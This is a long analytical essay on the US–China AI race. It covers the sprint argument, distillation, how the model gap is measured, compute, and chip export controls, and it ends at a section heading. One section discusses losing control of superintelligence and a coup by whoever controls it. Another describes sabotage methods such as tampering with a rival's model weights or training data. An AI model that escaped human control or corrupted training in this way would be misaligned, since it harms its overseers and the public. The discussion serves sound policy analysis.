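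This evidence comes from a period when companies sold their best models to the public. Rivals could study those models and train their own on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported large-scale distillation by Chinese laboratories or others, though Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats it as only part of the reason for China's progress. Rivals could not distil a model that a company kept for its own research. The record of fast imitation is therefore weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion than about ordinary competition.

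Theft could close the gap much faster. Aschenbrenner thought it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and warned that a stolen copy of an automated researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says China has "almost certainly" already penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders can't check that, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If security stays as poor as Aschenbrenner described, an American sprint might fund China's AGI as well as America's.

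### Turning a lead into dominance

The Gulf War is a poor guide to what a country could do with a few months' lead in AI. The coalition already had large numbers of advanced weapons and crews trained to use them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A superintelligence in a data centre would at first produce only designs and software. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, points out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that people would still have to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the battlefield. Bauschard was replying to Amodei, who had just called for slower development but still thought that a lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

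Armies are also slow to adopt software. Graylin writes that a model can take more than 12 months to be approved for classified American military work, and cites reports that the Pentagon planned its 2026 operations against Iran with a Claude model that was 20 months old. A government could presumably cut such delays in an emergency, but it would then be relying on a barely tested model in a war.

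Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, doubts that there is a single thing to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he divides the competition into the best models, the chips and data centres, the spread of each country's technology abroad, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically carry over to another. He expects an "asymmetric" result in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models and put AI into factories and vehicles.

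That describes 2026 well, but sprinters have a fair answer. They expect superintelligence to be better than people at nearly everything, including robotics and chip design, so a lead in models would carry over to the rest. Even then, factories would take time to build. China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, by Graylin's figures, so if it copied or stole the designs, it might build the drones first.

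Hacking needs no factories, so it is the most plausible way to use a short lead. Whether it would settle the competition depends on how large an advantage it could give. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could, for example, destroy a rival's power grid and other infrastructure, but the rival would keep its nuclear weapons. Only a "strategic monopoly" would settle the competition, because the country could then neutralise those weapons too, leaving the rival at its mercy.

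To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would have to neutralise nearly every warhead. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States would probably not risk losing even one major city to win a war with China. The leader would therefore need great confidence in an untested first strike. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. They add that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Nobody can rule out that it could, but a country that sprints needs this to be likely while its lead lasts.

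The leader must also be willing to use its lead. While only the United States had the bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes to stop the Soviet Union from rising, but Washington did not carry them out. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but again the United States did not act. Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would instead use its lead in AI to impose safety rules and offer other countries the peaceful benefits, as it had with nuclear technology. But the Soviet Union and China both had the bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That precedent suggests that the leader can restrain small countries, whereas the sprint argument needs it to restrain a major rival.

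Timing is also a problem for the argument that the leader would dominate through economic growth. Aschenbrenner thought growth might reach tens of per cent a year, so that the leader's economy would dwarf the others within a decade. If the American economy grew by 30% a year and China's began to do the same one year later, China's economy would be about 23% smaller than if both had started together, and the gap would not widen in percentage terms after that. America's economy would dwarf China's only if China had no such boom or grew much more slowly.

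Roggeveen points out that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. A planner should therefore favour sprinting only if they expect something like an all-out war with China, or a weapon that outclasses nuclear ones.

### What the rival would do in the meantime

Rivals may not wait for the leader to finish. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a country close to a strategic monopoly should expect others to sabotage its project. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival has reason to attack because it would be at the mercy of a leader that controlled its superintelligence,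 and everyone would be in danger if the leader lost control.

The attacks could escalate, beginning with spying to identify targets. Insiders might then tamper with a model's weights or training data, and hackers might covertly disrupt training so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply could come next, followed by missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

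"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be an especially bad idea. Satellites could easily spot a huge compound in the desert, many of the project's best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and Beijing would know that it was meant to dominate China. The paper proposes instead that both countries accept that their AI projects are vulnerable to attack, and keep the standoff stable by saying clearly what would provoke one, building data centres away from cities and letting each other see what goes on inside.

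If the United States could sabotage a Chinese bid for dominance, it would have much less reason to sprint, because it would not have to get there first. If sabotage didn't work, the sprinters' fear of coming second would still apply.

There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would work reliably. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it would probably slow progress without stopping it for good, and that threatening sabotage risks military escalation. If projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But if a rival were plainly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, they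 think leaders might run the kind of risk that President Kennedy ran over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

But an intelligence explosion may be harder to detect than a missile launch. Even METR, with 11 weeks of inside access to Anthropic, could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range. A spy agency might easily miss the start of an explosion or see one that wasn't happening, and a false alarm could start a war.

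Katzke and Futerman argue that the threat of a Chinese attack undermines the case for sprinting. An American project could avoid provoking an attack in three ways. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing, so America doesn't need to either. America might hide the project, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it thinks it can win, which means the race is close and America has no time for safety.

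Their trap leads to war only if Beijing is both able and willing to attack, so it shows that war is a serious risk but not certain. Beijing could also respond in other ways. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

### Whether China seeks the same prize

In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner described what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognised the importance of AGI, and he advised Americans to assume a full-scale Chinese effort. He did not claim that Beijing was already racing.

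China's published plans still don't show a push for AGI, as Transformer found when it read them. Brookings describes Chinese companies competing to make AI cheaper, get more people to use it and build it into physical products, helped by a five-year plan that makes robots and other "embodied AI" a target industry. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, but they are exceptions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, a Chinese expert told a meeting in Tokyo that there is some interest in AGI but that it doesn't drive Party policy or most investment. This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits the other evidence.

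China's behaviour is better evidence of its intentions than its documents. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish most of their leading models for anyone to download, often with detailed papers on how they made them. If Beijing believed these models were about to become decisive weapons, it would hardly let companies give them away. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip, Beijing required its companies to get permission to buy it. Graylin, writing in 2026, cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that none had yet been sold. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would want every good chip it could get. Beijing seems to care more about building its own chip industry, as a country preparing for a long race would.

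Julian Gewirtz warns that China may be hiding a commitment to AGI, which would not appear in its public plans. A project large enough to win would be hard to hide, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give in the American case, and it would use many of the advanced chips that China is short of. Beijing could much more easily hide preparations, such as a small research team and a plan to take over companies' data centres at short notice. Graylin, who presents Chinese AI as a fierce commercial market, concedes that the state can direct these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake. Gewirtz's warning is therefore more convincing about how fast China could change course than about what it is doing now.

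A competitor doesn't have to be a government, either. American companies are pursuing AGI without a Manhattan Project, and DeepSeek or Alibaba could do the same with fewer chips. The Wire China describes the race to AGI as one between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. That may be true of who is ahead today, but it offers little reassurance if Chinese companies are only a few months behind.

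Beijing wants to lead in AI in some sense. Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated it for putting China ahead. US Senator Chuck Schumer relayed talk of a "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder think such claims reinforce themselves, because officials use them to justify spending and restrictions, which the other side then cites as proof of a race. An openly declared American sprint would be the most obvious way to persuade Beijing to start its own.

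### Whether the winner would stay in control

A country that built superintelligence and lost control of it would not have won. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sprinters' own assumptions make this outcome more likely and worse, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. If a system can overpower every other country's army, it can also overpower its owner's. And if a lead of months is decisive, AI must be improving extremely fast, so researchers have very little time to check that their methods of control still work on each new system. A race also gives them a reason to use chips to make AI more capable rather than safer.

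Aschenbrenner agreed that a close race would be terrifying, but took this as a reason to sprint. With a two-year lead, the United States could "cash in" some of it, for example by pausing for six months during the intelligence explosion to work on safety, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin. This is the sprinters' best reply, and it would make sense if America were far ahead and going faster reliably lengthened its lead. But sprinting may provoke China to speed up, and theft can shorten a lead overnight. The reply also depends on someone deciding to stop while a rival is closing in. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

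Officials might go ahead even if they understood the danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast such odds with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set in the 1940s, when scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

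Even if a superintelligence obeyed orders, it would matter who gave them. Aschenbrenner wants America to win so that no dictator can use superintelligence to crush opposition for ever. Katzke and Futerman reply that whichever company, project leader or part of the security services controlled it in the United States would have the same advantage over other Americans as the country had over China. A coup would become much easier, and few people would be watching for one if the project were built quickly and in secret.

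They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back. If only one builds superintelligence, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if both race, each gets 1. A country that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back, and a country that expects a race does best by racing. (In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing would be best in either case.)

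With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0, which is nearer to what sprinters believe, a country should hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman are right that both countries could prefer restraint, but a country that greatly fears coming second would first need strong evidence that the other will hold back.

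Graylin uses the same game, also called the stag hunt, to reach a different conclusion. Two hunters can catch a stag together or hares separately, but one who hunts the stag alone goes hungry. Graylin compares superintelligence to the stag, which America is chasing alone, and useful everyday AI to the hares, which China is collecting. The comparison is weak because one country may be able to build superintelligence alone, while a lone hunter can't catch the stag. Graylin's argument for spreading AI through the economy is stronger without it.

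### What the sprint cannot do without

Some of the five beliefs matter more than others. A sprinter can give up the belief that the lead grows, as long as it lasts long enough for the leader to disarm its rival. A sprinter can also be unsure of China's intentions, because China might still get there through a company or after a late start. But if China is neither close nor hurrying, most of the case for haste is gone, because the United States can arrive first without cancelling submarines or skipping safety tests.

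The case for a sprint is weaker without rapid self-improvement. If AI improves gradually, rivals have time to copy it, steal it or prepare defences, and the long-race advice to spread it through the economy looks stronger. The case fails without the claims about dominance and control. If a lead can't neutralise China's nuclear weapons or keep China from achieving the same growth, coming second is harmful, but a country can recover from it. If nobody can control the resulting AI, there is no advantage in building it first.

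Someone who gives each of the five beliefs an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a one-in-three chance. They should also see about an 8% chance that the first four hold but control fails, in which case the United States would lose everything despite winning the race. Sprinters can reply that a one-in-three chance is good enough when the alternative is permanent subjection to Beijing. But preventing a Chinese monopoly takes less than a sprint. If leads are short, the United States only has to stay close enough that China never has superintelligence to itself for long, and guard its own models well enough that China can't steal them.

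## Measuring who is ahead in models, computing power and use

Even a country that only has to stay close to its rival needs to know how close it is, and supporters of the three positions measure this differently. Sprinters compare the best model in each country, including models that companies have built but not released, and the compute available for the next one. People who expect a long race care more about how many factories, offices and foreign developers use each country's AI, and what it costs them. Sceptics look for profits or higher productivity, and so far there is little evidence of either in the United States or China.

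### Turning test scores into months

To measure a gap in months, an evaluator tests a Chinese model, finds the first American model that did as well, and counts the time between the two releases. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's overall ability was about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.2's release to 11 December 2025, so the gap is 187 days, or about six months.

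The length of the gap depends on which model it is counted from. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released three weeks before GPT-5.2, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's own index. Counting from Gemini's release would make the gap nearly seven months.

Combining many tests into one score is harder. CAISI (2026) explains its method in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. The method is based on the statistics of school exams and treats each model as a student and each task as a question. Every model gets an ability score and every task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. CAISI finds the scores that best fit the results, then puts them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

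DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model did about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so an eight-month lag can mean a large difference in what models can do.

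A lead measured in months can also differ from what the same lead in points would suggest. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points on its index. That compares open models with closed ones, not China with America, but many of the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. The four-month and eight-point averages could both be right if the frontier rose faster in 2026 than before.

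### The estimates in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Graylin, a critic of the sprint, put the overall gap at two to three months in 2026 but did not explain how he got the figure.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
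|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | Average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months, from the release dates |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Graylin, 2026 | Frontier models, method not given | 2 to 3 months |

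On 16 July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It ranked third in the world for general intelligence that month, according to Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026), which also quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile". American officials had taken comfort from estimates that the United States led by six to 12 months, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have disappeared.

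A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave reason to doubt it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choice, which the best models achieved on about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 had nearly caught up on general rankings but not at hacking, the skill that a country with a short lead would most want.

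In October, the state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. These estimates don't strictly conflict, because the 3% gap is a comparison of scores and the nine-month lag is a possible future. A reasonable reading of the independent tests is that China's best public models were about four to eight months behind in mid-2026, with Kimi K3 perhaps closer on everyday tasks.

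### What distorts the estimates

Percentages like China Daily's are common. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, relays an estimate of that size by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, down from 9% a month before. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how hard the test was, because any two good models will score about the same on an easy one. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of advanced high school mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

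PortBench is also private, so a developer can't train a model on its questions or choose to report it because the results look good. The choice of tests makes a big difference. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on the tests that CAISI chose before seeing any results, the gap was eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot likewise published results on 35 benchmarks, with Kimi K3 beating Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. CAISI isn't neutral either, as an agency of one of the competitors, but it publishes its methods, and the British hacking results are broadly similar to its own.

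The second distortion makes China look closer to the United States than it is. All these estimates compare models that the public can use, and American companies often hold theirs back for months. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article on how Chinese laboratories keep up, guesses that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, and says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models in-house. Epoch AI's data, for example, give OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. If an American company waits four months to release a model and a Chinese one waits a week, a six-month gap between their public models means a gap of nearly ten months between the laboratories.

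Sprinters should care more about the ten-month figure, because AI research is sped up by the models inside the laboratory. The six-month figure matters more to someone trying to sell American AI abroad, since customers can only buy what is on sale. The difference between the two figures could shrink if Chinese companies also start delaying releases. Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. It did so because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

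### Distillation

Some of China's progress comes from distilling American models, that is, training on their answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American laboratories object when a rival distils their models, particularly through networks of accounts that hide its identity.

This was the subject of a House hearing on 16 April 2026, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". One witness was Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Webster counts among the marathoners. In his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) called the campaigns serious and said the United States should prevent them, but he thought they could improve a model only so far. Chinese laboratories also publish papers with new methods that American researchers recognise as real advances, and as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS,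 a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022.

That month the White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation, both houses of Congress took up bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a way to coordinate their defences. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes these steps and argues that America is treating a widely accepted technique as theft. Graylin makes a similar complaint and adds that American companies copy Chinese ones too. The American company Cursor said it had trained its own coding model, which turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's case is different, though, because Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to build on.

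Whether distillation is theft matters less for measuring the race than how far behind China would be without it. A company that learns mainly from its rival's answers can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake. If distillation explains most of China's position, the gap should widen as American companies block it or keep their best models to themselves. If it explains little, the crackdown will hardly change the scores. Ahmed gives both the crackdown and export controls as reasons China may fall further behind, so a wider gap in 2027 would not by itself show which was responsible.

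### Computing power

America's lead in compute is much larger than its lead in models. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of known AI supercomputers in March 2025 and China about 15%. Their data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and owners in both countries keep some machines secret, so the shares are rough.

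American companies also spend more on AI than Chinese ones. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and America's four largest cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. The gap exists partly because American export rules deny China the best chips, but also because Chinese companies have far less money.

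China is trying to make its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese makers had nearly 41%, with Huawei accounting for about half of that. In 2026 Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips, and its competitor Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. These numbers overstate China's progress, because Chinese companies won much of their share in a market where American rules keep out Nvidia's best products. Chan also expects each Chinese chip to stay well behind its American equivalent. Huawei makes up for this by wiring many chips into one large system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

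Chip factories are China's immediate bottleneck. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and China cannot buy. Chinese factories use older machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and makes the good ones expensive. SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to raise output of advanced chips within one to two years from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year (a wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into many chips). A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away. For now, as the consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent, China's AI developers can't get enough domestic chips.

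Sprinters treat compute as the most important measure, since it limits both the size of the next model and the number of automated researchers a country could run. But China's chip shortage also hurts it in a long race, where compute is used for inference. A country short of chips can't run AI for every factory and office, however good its models are. Chinese developers can partly avoid this problem abroad by publishing their models' weights, because foreign users run the models on their own chips.

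### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Most people in the long-race camp think use matters more than invention, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gave them a historical theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that the winner is the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries and prompts further inventions wherever people adopt it. The gains arrive decades after the invention, so being first by a few years matters little. Ding disputes an older account in which a country rises by dominating a new industry, such as cotton or chemicals, and collecting the profits before others catch up.

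Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions:

- Britain pulled ahead of its rivals from the late eighteenth century. The older account credits cotton, but Ding credits iron machinery, which spread through many trades. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, while Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines.
- The United States overtook Britain before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals, and many of the period's famous inventions were European. Ding argues that America's advantage was in machine tools and interchangeable parts, which its manufacturers carried from guns to sewing machines and bicycles.
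- Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It never did. American companies spread computers through more of their economy, helped by universities that trained far more people in computer science.

The Japanese case is the most useful of the three, because the older account predicts a change of leader that didn't happen.

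The mechanism in all three cases is what Ding calls skill infrastructure. A few inventors can create a technology, but spreading it takes many ordinary engineers, with shared standards and close ties to researchers. Land-grant colleges provided this for American manufacturing. For AI, this means a country should care about the people who can make a model work in an insurance office or a hospital, and about more than a handful of top universities. By Ding's count, 159 American universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

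Ding therefore thinks that China is better at inventing than at spreading what it invents, and that people who count its patents and papers overrate the country. Some admirers of his theory, in which adoption decides the competition, miss that his reading of the evidence favoured the United States.

Other historians explain the same events differently. The economic historian Robert Allen argued that Britain mechanised because its wages were high and its coal was cheap, so machines paid for themselves there sooner than in France. Gavin Wright traced much of America's industrial success to its abundant minerals. Japan's rise stalled after a huge crash in property and share prices, which had little to do with computer science. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, by Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda (2023), supports Ding, at least on Britain. It found that industry grew fastest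 in English counties with many skilled mechanics and low wages, whereas Allen's account would suggest faster growth where wages were high.

Three cases are too few to prove Ding's theory, and a general-purpose technology is much easier to identify a century later than at the time. The theory also explains economic power over decades, so it doesn't help in assessing a weapon that might work next year. It is still a good reason to distrust comparisons based on models alone. Whether it favours China or America depends on how fast each is spreading AI, which Ding's count of universities measures only indirectly.

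### The races China is running

Chan told the House committee that if everything depended on compute and a race to AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage. He thinks China is mostly competing on cost, adoption, AI-driven machines and domestically made chips.

Chinese laboratories have had to work hard on efficiency. Many of their models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, a design called mixture of experts. They also store numbers with less precision, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. Graylin says Chinese models released in early 2026 cost about a tenth as much as American frontier models and performed within a few per cent of them. The saving is much smaller against an American model of similar ability. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the DeepSeek model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost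 ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

Beijing's main policy for AI adoption is the "AI Plus" (AI+) Initiative, which does not mention AGI. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines set a target for new AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are easy to meet on paper, since officials can count phones whose owners never open the AI assistant. In 2024 the USCC, a US commission, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Its March 2026 paper, *Two Loops*, describes China as organised around open development and rapid deployment, and argues that this reinforces China's industrial strength.

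Chinese models are very popular with developers who want free models. They have passed American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and developers there now make more adapted versions of them. According to Graylin, Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 700 million downloads and 180,000 adapted versions. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. In April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, were Chinese.

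These download figures leave out most of the AI that American companies sell. ChatGPT, OpenAI's most popular product, isn't counted because nobody downloads its weights. A developer can also download a model ten times and never run it. Chan points out that the closed American models earn far more money. Downloads are good evidence of which models developers build on, but much weaker evidence of which country's AI is used more.

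China's strongest claim to a lead is in robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024 and about 34,000 in American ones. China has many times more factory workers, so the gap per worker is much smaller, and most industrial robots repeat fixed movements without any modern AI. Still, a country that makes and installs so many robots has the suppliers and technicians it would need to put better AI into them. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and a new $138 billion state venture fund has AI-driven machines as a key target. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but may struggle to manufacture at China's scale.

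Use by ordinary businesses is the measure closest to Ding's theory, but the data on it are poor. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, only about one in ten American companies reported using AI to produce goods or services in late 2025. Comparing the two countries requires asking companies in both the same question. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the survey's results for China's AI in the physical world were impressive. That fits the figures on robots, but it doesn't show that China is ahead in offices, where language models are mostly used and American software companies are strong.

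### The sprinters' reply

A sprinter can accept all of this and still say it won't matter. Steam engines and computers spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, which is why Ding's mechanics and programmers were so important. AGI could do the work of those mechanics and programmers. A company adopting it wouldn't have to find scarce engineers, because the system could study the company's records, write the software and train the staff. If so, the country with the best AI would also be the fastest to adopt it, and China's head start in deploying weaker models would soon matter little.

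The value of a lead depends on how long adoption takes. If a country is six months ahead and its economy adopts a new model at a steady rate over ten years, it will be only 5% of the way through when its rival gets an equally good model. If adoption takes one year, it will be halfway through. The sprinters' reply therefore holds only if the lead becomes much longer than today's or adoption becomes much faster, and they expect AGI to bring both.

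Anthropic's research staff have adopted AI about as quickly as sprinters would predict, but they are not typical users. The reply is most convincing for work done entirely on computers and least convincing for manufacturing, where someone still has to build the machines. A better test would be whether companies with no AI specialists, such as small insurers or accountants, can hand whole jobs to the newest American models within months of release. If they can, the skill base Ding describes will matter much less than it did for steam or computers, and even a six-month lead could be a large advantage.

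## Deciding which chips China may buy or rent

Washington can affect computing power more directly than anything else the two countries compete over, because the best AI chips depend on American designs and the government can stop companies from exporting them. Its four main choices are to deny China all advanced chips, let it buy only older or weaker ones, let it buy whatever it wants, or control what Chinese companies rent in data centres outside China. Since 2022 two administrations have moved between the first two. In November 2026 the Trump administration added controls on renting.

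### What each choice is for

The case for denying China chips starts with how many a leading model needs. CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. If so, a country that can't get millions of good chips can't compete at the frontier, however clever its researchers are. CSIS describes a strategy of widening the gap by cutting off China's supply while America and its partners build up their own.

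Sprinters find this argument the most persuasive, though a chip shortage would hurt China in a long race too. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) that the chips also serve China's armed forces and its surveillance of minorities and dissidents. Even someone who does not believe AGI is achievable therefore has a reason to deny China the chips.

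One argument for selling is that it keeps Chinese developers using Nvidia's chips. Developers who have written software for those chips must redo much of it to move to Huawei's, so each sale makes the next more likely. Another is that Chinese customers help pay for Nvidia's research, and if they can't buy from Nvidia they will help pay for Huawei's. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chip, enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

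That plan works only while the chip on offer is better than Huawei's. As Huawei improves, Washington has to offer better chips, and eventually a chip good enough to keep customers loyal is also good enough to train a strong model. By December 2025, five months after Lutnick's remark, Washington was offering Nvidia's second-best chip.

Selling China every kind of chip would bring in the most money and make China most dependent on American chips, but the United States would give up its lead in compute. American laboratories also want these chips, so when factories can't make enough, sales to China leave fewer for American companies.

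Renting chips to China is a middle option between selling them and denying access. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told the Senate Banking Committee in December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. That is right for a company that wants to train a model this month. But a cloud provider can cut off a customer, and a government can order it to do so, whereas nobody in Washington can switch off a chip in Shenzhen. Someone who wants China to depend on American technology should therefore prefer renting to selling, though someone who expects AGI within two years has less reason to care about the difference.

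Sceptics have a different reason to relax chip controls. Webster thinks they would welcome Chinese overspending on AI, since money spent on idle data centres can't be spent on warships. But the sums are small. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their launch in 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about a thousandth of China's annual output, so even if every chip had gone to waste, the loss would hardly have weakened the country. If the sceptics are wrong about AI, their policy would have helped to equip a rival for very little in return.

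People who want America to build AI as fast as possible disagree about selling chips to China. The sprinters Webster describes want a strict embargo, and Amodei has asked for tighter controls. Huang and David Sacks also want rapid American development with few restraints, but both have defended selling to China. The two camps differ on why speed matters. If the first AGI decides the competition within a few years, the United States has no time to benefit from China's dependence on Nvidia, and each chip sold could run another automated researcher for China. If winning means having the world use American technology, refusing to sell to one of the largest markets makes little sense.

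### From the first controls to the H200

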